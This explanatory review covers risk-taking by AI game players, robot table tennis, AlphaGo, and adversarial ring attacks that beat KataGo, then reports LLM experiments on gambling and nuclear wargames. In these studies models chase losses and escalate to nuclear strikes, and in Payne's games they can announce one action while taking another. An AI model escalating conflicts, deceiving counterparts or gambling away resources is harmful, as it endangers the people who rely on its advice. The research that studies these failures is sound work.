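| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 25 March | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 25 March | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 21 April | 100% | Yes |

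In matches with external umpires, Ace beat four professionals at least once but lost most of its matches against Ryuzaki. Ono was the only player it never beat. His best ranking is the lowest of the four men's, so he may have won because his style was well suited to playing Ace. The professionals were facing the robot for the first time, so the results don't show how well it would do against opponents who had studied it.

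Sony AI changed many things between the 2025 and 2026 matches:

- Ball detection took 8.5 milliseconds instead of about 10.
- The network that controls the arm doubled in size to about 4.5 million weights (adjustable numbers), and the network that evaluates its actions during training grew eightfold to about 51.5 million.
- A new reward encouraged Ace to anticipate the ball's flight and move towards the hitting position early.
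- The arm became lighter, with stronger motors.

Because Sony AI made these changes together, the matches cannot show how much each one helped.

In 2025, Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace had a total reaction time of 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. Balls can travel faster than 20 metres per second, according to the company's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. At 20 metres per second, a ball travels 40 centimetres in Ace's reaction time. In an elite player's, it travels about 4.6 metres, more than the length of the table. A human player therefore has to start guessing where the ball will go before the opponent hits it.

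Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist whose peak ranking was the highest of the eight, said Ace always seemed to be waiting wherever she hit the ball. She said it moved early, stopped and only then hit, so she could not predict the direction of its shots. The reward for anticipation probably encouraged Ace to do this, because the reward was larger when the robot's base moved less between the bounce and the hit. Hirano said few strong players hit while moving, so people can also stop first if they arrive in time.

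Hirano also lacked the signs of emotion that she uses against people. When she is ahead, she expects a human opponent to be discouraged and may attack more, but Ace "just resets" after a mistake. Mayuka Taira, the professional who lost to Ace in December, made a similar comment in Dunham's Reuters report.

Ace's main strength is consistency rather than power. In the 2026 matches, its shots were about as fast as the professionals', but it could not match their highest spin. Hirano said it made no mistakes in a steady rally. She thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with better serves or more power could break through its defence.

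Rallies against Ace lasted five shots on average, compared with 3.9 between people, according to Techlicious. A small advantage in consistency can decide a match. Suppose two players hit alternately, each is equally likely to start, and one misses 18% of shots while the other misses 22%. Rallies then last about five shots, and the steadier player wins about 56% of points, 70% of games to 11 and 78% of best-of-three matches without hitting any unreturnable shots.

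### How precision affected risk

The drones used their precision to fly faster and closer to the gates, and crashes caused most of Swift's losses. Swift took this risk in every race, whether it was ahead or behind. GT Sophy's precision made it faster without braking later, and its designers set how much risk of contact it took. Ace mostly used its precision to make fewer errors, but as it improved, it began to aim closer to the edge of the table, as an accurate player should.

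Ignoring the score is a smaller weakness in table tennis than in racing. If one point does not affect the next, a player who wants to win the match should always choose the shot most likely to win the current point, whatever the score. In a race, a lead carries over from one gate to the next, so a drone that is far ahead can give up some of its lead to finish more safely. But points in a real match are not completely independent, since players tire and learn, and Ace's designers say it still needs to improve at planning over a whole match.

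## Go and chess records, and programs built to beat the machines

Go and chess don't require aim or quick reactions. Anyone can make any legal move, so an unfamiliar move from a program comes from how it calculates and evaluates positions. The archives of human games are also large enough for researchers to check whether people later started playing the same moves.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White receives bonus points, called komi, for moving second, and the komi was 7.5 points in AlphaGo's matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie.

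### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players thought a stone that far out gave the opponent too much territory between it and the edge, and one commentator thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, says in an account published by Google Arts & Culture that the move "goes against all conventional teaching".

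Google put the chance of a person playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The figure came from an AlphaGo network trained on records of expert games to estimate how likely a strong player was to choose each legal move. About 325 points were empty at the time, so someone choosing among them at random would have been about 30 times as likely to play the move as an expert was by the network's estimate. But experts avoid most empty points because a stone there would be useless, so a low probability doesn't distinguish a good rare move from a pointless one. AlphaGo chose the move because its search found that it led to good results later in the game.

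Such a small estimate is also hard to check, because checking it would take records of tens of thousands of similar positions. Google gave the same estimate of 1 in 10,000 for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee, a human, played.

The move turned out well. The Go programmer Anders Kierulf, in *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (2016), notes that it made two of AlphaGo's odd earlier moves work and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in the area. KataGo, a newer program, analysed the game for AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) and would have played the same move after making one other exchange.

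### Giving points away

AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. Irpan (2016) gave this as the reason for the seemingly bad moves that commentators noticed in its second game against Lee, which gave up points. All five games against Lee ended in resignation, so there was no final score. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the program takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk".

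When AlphaGo is ahead, it sensibly gives up some points to make its win safer. If it leads by ten points, for example, giving up six to end a dangerous fight may make it more likely to win. But it may also give up points for no benefit, because a program that counts only wins treats two moves that are certain to win as equal, even if one wins by more. Ke's half-point defeat is therefore poor evidence that he came close to winning.

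In the fourth game against Lee, AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, its reply to Lee's surprising 78th. Its estimated chance of winning was still about 70% then and didn't collapse until around move 87, according to messages from Hassabis quoted in *Human outsmarts AI*. After that it played some moves that a club player would have rejected, and it resigned after move 180.

In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf examined two of AlphaGo's moves against Lee, 87 and 161. Both were threats that Lee could easily answer, and AlphaGo was worse off once he did. A player who is behind should take more risks, but these were bad ones because they could work only if a champion overlooked an obvious threat.

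Kierulf blames the way AlphaGo's search averaged its results. Suppose a quiet move leaves the program with a 10% chance of winning. A threat leaves it with 8% if the opponent answers and 90% if the opponent plays elsewhere. If the search spends 5% of its trials on the opponent playing elsewhere, the threat's average is

0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.1%

and the program prefers it to the quiet move. A strong opponent always answers, so the true figure is 8%. When the program is well ahead, a false gain of this size seldom matters, because it has many sound moves with better averages. The goal of winning at any margin therefore explains only part of the bad play in this game. A program with the same goal and better estimates would have looked for complications that Lee might really have misjudged.

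Simply rewarding the score instead of the win would make a program weaker. Suppose one line of play wins by 60 points 20% of the time and otherwise loses by 5, for an average of +8, while another always wins by half a point. A program that maximised its average score would choose the first and lose four games out of five.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues, in *SAI*, proposed a compromise and tested it on a small board of 7 by 7 lines. Their network estimates the chance of winning if the player had x extra points:

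P(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the player's expected lead after komi and β measures how settled the game is. Suppose β is 2 and the program must choose between a move that keeps a ten-point lead and one that lets it shrink to four. Its actual chance of winning is above 99.9% either way. With eight fewer points, its chance would be 98% after the first move and 0.03% after the second. The program averages its chances over a range of such hypothetical handicaps, so it plays for a larger margin without risking the win.

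KataGo, an open-source program released in 2019, also includes the score in its goal. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, its developer, posting as lightvector, writes that it maximises the sum of two utilities, one for winning or losing and one for the score. AlphaGo's careless endgames therefore resulted from the goal its designers chose, and an equally precise program with a different goal would not necessarily play that way.

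### What professionals took up

Professionals began copying AlphaGo within a year of the Lee match. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes an early invasion of the corner at its 3-3 point, on the third line from each edge. Teachers had long considered this unsuitable for the opening, because the textbook sequence gives the opponent a strong wall facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the textbook exchanges, which made its corner slightly less secure but also weakened the opponent's wall. At least one professional had already tried this in an official game, and the leading Korean player Kim Jiseok had won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's corner sequences. Ke Jie also used the 3-3 point in his opening in the game he lost by half a point. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) notes that people rarely open there but that AlphaGo favoured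 it.

A corner sequence is easy to copy because a player can memorise it, but other moves depend on the whole board. In one game AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, where, according to a traditional saying, there is "only defeat", because keeping White's groups apart was worth more in that position than the strength White gained. A player can learn from the game that second-line stones are sometimes right, but still has to judge when to play them.

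Fear may keep people from some moves. In its last game against Lee, AlphaGo built a large framework and attacked a black group inside it. If the group had lived, AlphaGo would have been in deep trouble. Fan says in *Game 5* that two of the attacking moves would have taken "immense courage for a human". AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning rose from a little above 70% before the attack to 76% after it. Lee backed away from the fight, which Fan thinks he would normally have accepted.

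*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of what happened next. It covers more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, the researchers used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after the professional's move and after the moves the program would have chosen. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 for every human move.

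Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Shin and colleagues also counted moves that hadn't been played at that point in any earlier game in their records. These new moves became more common and became associated with better decisions. This suggests that players were exploring as well as memorising the programs' moves, though a move copied from a program counts as new the first time a professional plays it.

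The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues say only that they may have. Cerioli and colleagues found that professional style was already changing before AlphaGo. A program also did the grading, so a player who learns to favor the moves it rates highly will score better even where its ratings are wrong. This probably matters little in ordinary positions, because the programs are so much stronger than people.

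In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing itself. They developed a way to extract concepts from it that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. Four top grandmasters studied positions chosen to illustrate these concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

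Four players is a small sample, and solving a position chosen to illustrate an idea is easier than noticing during a game that the idea applies. But the result, together with the professionals' adoption of such strategies in Go, is good evidence that people had the skill to use many of these strategies and had simply missed them, either because they couldn't calculate well enough to see that the strategies worked or because they had learned rules against them. The evidence is weaker on how much of a program's advantage people can take over, since a player who knows that a kind of move can be good still lacks the search that found it.

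### Strong engines as predictors of people

Strong chess programs play so differently from people that they predict human moves poorly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) showed this by testing existing engines, including an open-source version of AlphaZero, against records of human games. The paper also introduced Maia, a modified AlphaZero trained on human games from the website Lichess. Maia predicts moves without searching ahead and was much more accurate than the existing engines. It can be tuned to players of a particular strength. The paper also describes a separate network trained to predict when a person is about to make a serious mistake.

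According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), Maia matches more than half of people's chess moves, even though a player has over 30 legal moves per turn on average. It also shares some human biases. Compared with Leela, a strong engine, it chooses captures and checks over quieter moves more often and plays less on the sides of the board. People are also known to overlook retreats, but Maia did not show this bias.

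Bad moves are harder to predict than good ones. *Maia-2* (2024), which covers all skill levels with one model, explains that people try to avoid mistakes, so their mistakes are more random. Maia-2 improved on the original Maia more in predicting mistakes than in predicting the best moves. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25% improvement over Maia.

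A model of human play is similarly limited as a guide to how machines play. The network that gave move 37 a 1 in 10,000 chance predicted experts' moves reasonably well, but anyone who used it to predict AlphaGo's moves would have ruled that one out.

### Programs trained to beat KataGo

Professionals studied with KataGo for years without finding a reliable way to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network about any position but had no access to the network's weights.

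The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search, and training the attacker used 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. A simple rule about passing stopped the attack completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected version, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. The new attacker exploited a deeper weakness that was present with or without the rule.

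The new attacker leads KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The table shows results against KataGo without the passing rule. The number of positions KataGo searches per move measures how much computation it uses, and a few dozen are enough for superhuman play.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
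|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last row covers only 50 games, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. But searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, so more calculation is not a practical defence.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs easily beat the attacker. KataGo's average strength is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent who steers the game towards its weakness. Its own estimates of its chance of winning don't predict these losses either. They stayed above 99% for most of these games and often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured its ring of stones.

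People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then used its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method to beat several other leading programs.

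People could thus carry out the attack without a machine, although they had needed one to discover it. Nobody is known to have exploited the weakness in the years when people could learn only from their own games against KataGo, probably because a player trying to win normally has no reason to build such a position.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with these rings to start a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after more training against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

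In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They suspected that the usual network's design might make large rings hard to recognise.

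| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
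| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attackers used some form of the ring. Another attacker used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rules then forbid it to recapture. This attacker beat the December 2023 version 91% of the time at 512 positions per move, with only 6% as much training as KataGo.

The defences did make attacks harder to mount, and each worked well against the attack it was built for. The separately trained attacker almost always lost once KataGo searched more deeply. But KataGo did not learn the general idea. The rings differ in size and in the shape of the stones inside, and Tseng and colleagues say that people find all of them about equally easy to handle. KataGo needed new training for each variation, even though a novice who has seen one ring can defend against the next.

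Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that practises against itself faces an opponent with the same misjudgement, so neither side exploits it. Training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, might prevent this, as might the methods behind the best poker and Stratego programs, but the team tested neither. Their results apply to KataGo networks up to May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

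### When an expert calls a move a mistake

Experts were wrong to doubt move 37, but a beginner who saw KataGo ignore a surrounded ring would have been right to call it a blunder. The weight such an opinion deserves depends partly on how often the program blunders in that kind of position. Suppose experts object to 90% of a program's real blunders but also to 5% of its good moves. If one move in 1,000 is a blunder, an objection is correct only about 2% of the time. If an opponent has steered the game so that one move in 20 is a blunder, the same objection is correct about half the time. An observer should therefore usually trust a strong program against an ordinary opponent, but trust it much less against someone who is looking for its weaknesses.

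The program's own estimate of its winning chances doesn't reliably show whether a strange move is a mistake. In the last game against Lee, AlphaGo let a whole group die and seemed to have blundered again. Fan checked its records and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed, and AlphaGo went on to win. But in the previous game, the estimate stood at 70% just as AlphaGo made a real mistake. Agreement between programs is also weaker evidence than it seems. KataGo's high rating of move 37 supports the move, but several leading programs share the ring weakness, so they might all rate the same blunder highly.

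An objection to a machine's move is more useful when it comes with a line of play that anyone can test. The main objection to move 37 was that strong players didn't make such moves, which was true but gave no evidence about what would happen next. Someone who objects that KataGo neglects the ring can point to the moves that capture it, and playing a few turns will show whether they work.

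## Risk-taking by language models in controlled experiments

Watson and the poker programs choose an action by comparing numbers, such as the chance of winning after each possible bet, whereas a language model chooses by writing text. It learned first to predict human writing and then to give answers that people rate highly, and it usually has no separate estimate of its chance of winning. It can write an estimate while reasoning about a move, but it doesn't have to act on it. A language model may therefore take more risk in one test than in another with the same odds because of the wording of the prompt, the story around the decision or the model's training.

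### Poker

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* found that language models could not compete with traditional poker algorithms. The models relied on rules of thumb, misunderstood facts about the hand and sometimes took actions that contradicted their own reasoning. The poker program Pluribus can't contradict itself in this way, because it picks its action directly from the probabilities it has calculated.

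*LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) reports 15 two-player matches of 1,000 hands each, played between six models in January 2026. GPT-5.2 did best, winning 143 big blinds per 100 hands. A player who folded every hand would lose only 75, so its opponents, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, lost to it almost twice as fast on average as they would have by always folding. They must have put a lot of money into pots they lost.

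An earlier five-day poker tournament between nine chatbots pointed to similar weaknesses. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, most of the models had trouble with bluffing, basic maths and the effect of betting order, while OpenAI's o3 won by playing most consistently.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. GPT-5.2 came first again, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Vals AI also measured aggression as the share of decisions after the first three public cards in which a model bet or raised instead of checking or calling. This measure doesn't separate good aggression from recklessness, because whether a bet or raise is reckless depends on how often the opponents fold.

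In all three contests the models played only each other, so the results don't show how people would have done against them. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced another contest of this kind for February 2026, with two players per hand, to test how well models quantify uncertainty. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) instead tests each model against the same superhuman poker program and uses AIVAT to remove much of the luck from the results.

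### A slot machine that always favours the house

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a simulated slot machine, where, unlike in poker, risk is not mixed with skill. Each model started with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so every dollar bet lost 10 cents on average, and the best choice for preserving money was always to stop at once. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its own bet, from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, spread over 32 versions of the prompt.

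| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with self-chosen bets | Average self-chosen bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 |

The figures for $10 bets are low partly because a player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and the models stopped after about two to nine rounds on average.

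Lee and colleagues ran games in which the maximum bet was the same whether or not the model could choose to bet less. With a maximum of $70, Gemini-2.5-Flash went bankrupt in 20% of games when it had to bet the maximum every round, and in 62% when it could bet less. When it had the choice, it bet less on average ($48 compared with $65) but played twice as many rounds.

In one test, letting LLaMA-3.1-8B change its stake every round made it much more likely to go bankrupt. It went bankrupt in 85% of games under this condition, compared with 5% when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and 2% when the stake was fixed at $70. With the fixed stake, it usually stopped at its first loss, but when it could choose every round, it played about 16 rounds at an average stake of $31.

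This is close to the opposite of bold play. A gambler at this machine who wants to turn $100 into $300 has a 30% chance of succeeding by betting everything once, but only about an 8% chance with $10 bets. Judged by bet size alone, LLaMA would have seemed more careful when it could choose how much to bet, but it was then far more likely to lose everything.

Setting a goal also increased the risk of bankruptcy. In a second experiment, the models could stop or choose among three gambles with different spreads of results, all of which lost money on average. Asking a model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while telling it to maximise its reward made no difference. The targets didn't work as stopping points, and models openly raised them during play in 25–37% of the games with a goal.

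### Is "addiction" the right word?

In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the models bet a larger share of their money after a loss, raised their targets, and wrote about winning back what they had lost. Clinicians also look for these three behaviours in people. Lee and colleagues call the pattern "addiction-like" but say they are not claiming that the models feel craving or withdrawal.

When models chose their bets, the share of their money that they bet rose by 58% on average after a single loss. Part of that rise is also arithmetic, because a loss leaves a model with less money. A model that bets $20 of its $100, loses, and bets $20 again has raised its share from 20% to 25%.

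The behaviour also depended heavily on the prompt. Lee and colleagues added up to five elements to it, such as a request to set a target or a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern. When four of the models chose their own bets, 11.5% of games ended in bankruptcy with none of these additions and 59% with all five. In the tests with a matched maximum bet, the two GPT models never went bankrupt with the plain prompt, but they did in 40% and 56% of games with all five additions and a $70 maximum.

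People with a gambling problem often keep playing even when they know the odds are against them. The best evidence against the analogy between them and language models comes from a test in which the prompt stated that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is the best choice. With self-chosen bets, bankruptcies fell from 32% to 2% of games for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 15% to zero for Gemma-2-9B. LLaMA-3.1-8B fits the analogy better, since it still went bankrupt in 47% of games, down from 82%.

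Some of these models' behavior under some prompts can fairly be called "loss chasing", but "addiction" suggests a lasting condition, and each game started afresh. Lee and colleagues also compared the models only with one another. A human group given the same prompts might have done badly too, since many people lose money on slot machines with similar odds.

### Newer models and larger sums

The six models in the slot-machine experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and all are small or low-cost versions. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (November 2026) tested newer and stronger models. It measured the risk premium, the share of a gamble's average value that a player would give up to receive a guaranteed amount instead.

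Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had a risk premium of about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million, where they would have accepted about $8.5 million for certain instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, and its premium rose to about 8% at the highest stakes. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

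Most people would be more careful with $10 million than with $10, because the larger sum would change their lives. The models had nothing to gain or lose in either case. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* suggests that the models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data, but does not settle the question.

A model can change its behaviour with the stakes and still be reliably more cautious than another model. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested for such stable differences, and compared models with people, in three simulated tasks: flying a drone in wind, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. It found consistent risk attitudes in some models but not all.

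### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of countries in wargames, where the stakes are enormous but fictional. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including a version of GPT-4. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

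In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one action and take another. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

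At least one side crossed the threshold for battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These figures may slightly overstate actual nuclear use because they count every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, including two higher-ranked actions that only threaten cities.

No model used any of the eight options for making concessions in any of the 21 games, although the models sometimes reduced their level of violence. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, said, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation" (quoted by Tangermann in *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes*).

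Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a random accident in the simulation raised it to that level. Payne had given any nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the scale. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive. It counts 46 accidents and notes that Payne's totals for each model include the raised actions.

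### What the deadline did

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by the deadline, the side with more territory won, but 11 of the 12 games ended in an outright win. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two sets of games. Payne scored actions on a scale up to 1,000, where 175 is moving battlefield nuclear weapons forward, 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 850 is a threat to destroy major cities. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

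| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other two models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |

Claude Sonnet 4's median was 850 in both sets.

Under the theory of risk, a player who is behind and running out of time should change in some of the ways GPT-5.2 did. In one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. In its written reasoning, Claude interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

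But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, a nuclear attack was imminent and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would destroy the government and "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2's two all-out wars occurred in these scenarios. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario. To do so, researchers would have to run the same scenario many times with and without the deadline.

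The race for mineral deposits is better evidence that the deadline had an effect, because its prompt mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor national survival. GPT-5.2 still reached levels between 450 and 725 and won both games. However, the prompt also said the winner would take everything, which could have encouraged gambling by itself.

Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a strong reluctance to escalate, which pressure can overcome, but he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records.

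### Objections to the wargames

The scoring gave a player who cared only about winning the game good reason to escalate. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the rules didn't penalize millions of deaths, and both sides lost together only if both chose all-out war on the same turn. The models didn't know the exact scoring, but they could learn from the results of earlier turns.

Payne anticipates the related objection that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave in a certain way. He replies that all three received the same descriptions and played both sides, yet behaved very differently. This is a good reason to think the models themselves differ, but it doesn't show how any of them would act if the consequences were real.

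Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide evidence about language models, not about human crises. They find the escalation unsurprising because published writing on nuclear strategy has much about threats and resolve but little about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, and models learn from those statements. Even if this explanation is correct, the behaviour is just as relevant to someone who wants a model's advice in a crisis.

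League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, propose a different cause of escalation. They had AI players manage a border dispute between two nuclear powers, without a set objective or a list of actions to choose from. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received additional battlefield nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

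The slot-machine study also found that a goal increased risk-taking, which makes this explanation more plausible. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the objectives or the menu of actions explains the difference from Payne's results.

Payne's game had no human players, so it doesn't show how people would have acted under the same rules. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but they weren't playing under those rules, and League and Dawson note that wargames push human players towards action too. Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, offers the fairest comparison because it gave national security experts and language models the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario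 was framed. Lamparth's game had no nuclear options, and the models it tested are now several generations old.

### Changing only the words

Newer models are also sensitive to framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) ran a simulated dispute over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All eight escalated more often when the prompt used coercive language. The study defined escalation broadly, including harsh rhetoric and economic pressure.

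Even the language of the prompt can affect a model's decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) wrote out nine rounds of a growing conflict over a fictional resource and asked each model to make only the final decision. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons. The history, odds and stakes were the same in every version, and the language was the only difference. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

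The benchmark's designers also cite evidence that models change their decisions when researchers reword a crisis prompt or run it again. A single game is therefore weak evidence of a model's usual behaviour, and Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to draw firm statistical conclusions about many of his findings. The benchmark's designers repeat each question and shuffle the order of the answers, which shows how much a model's choices vary when nothing important has changed.

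## Predicting and evaluating such systems where failure is costly

People who supervise a system stronger than themselves cannot check each decision by working out what they would have done, but they may still be able to predict how the decisions will turn out. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how a person watching a program smarter than themselves becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final outcome.

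### Predicting the win but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that we can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. An amateur watching Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster would guess the same next move for either player, because the amateur can only guess what looks best. Yet the amateur expects Kasparov to win. Yudkowsky compares this to riding to the airport through an unfamiliar city while a friend drives. He can't predict a single turn, but he wouldn't get into the car unless he were confident of arriving.

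Some readers doubted that predicting an outcome without predicting the steps had anything to do with intelligence. One objected in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* that nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but a long series will be about half heads. Others discussed a pinball machine, in which the ball bounces unpredictably but always reaches the bottom. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* replied that someone who knows the probability of each bounce can work out where the ball will end up. But an amateur can't work out who will win from the probabilities they assign to Kasparov's moves.

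Arbital makes the same point with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is then identical for both players, but Deep Blue will probably win and RandomBlue will probably lose. A surprising move is probably bad if it comes from RandomBlue, but from Deep Blue it suggests that the program has found something better than the move the observer thought most likely.

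Predicting that the friend will arrive safely assumes that they want to reach the airport, plan well enough and know the city. The equivalent assumptions about game-playing systems can be wrong. Anyone who thought AlphaGo's goal was to win by as many points as possible would have misread its endgames. A language model may not have a fixed goal, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in wargames with a deadline than in those without one. KataGo's losses to the ring attack showed that a system with a strong record can still be weak in a particular case.

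A forecast based on a system's goal also covers only the outcomes included in that goal. A passenger being driven to the airport can predict arriving there, but not whether the driver will run a red light on the way. Heron's dogfighting program won as its designers intended, but came close to colliding with its opponents, which the scoring didn't penalise.

In simple situations, an observer can predict the actions too. Arbital notes that the uncertainty may disappear in a small, closed domain where people already know the best play. For example, a *Jeopardy!* viewer with a pencil can often work out the leader's standard final bet to the dollar.

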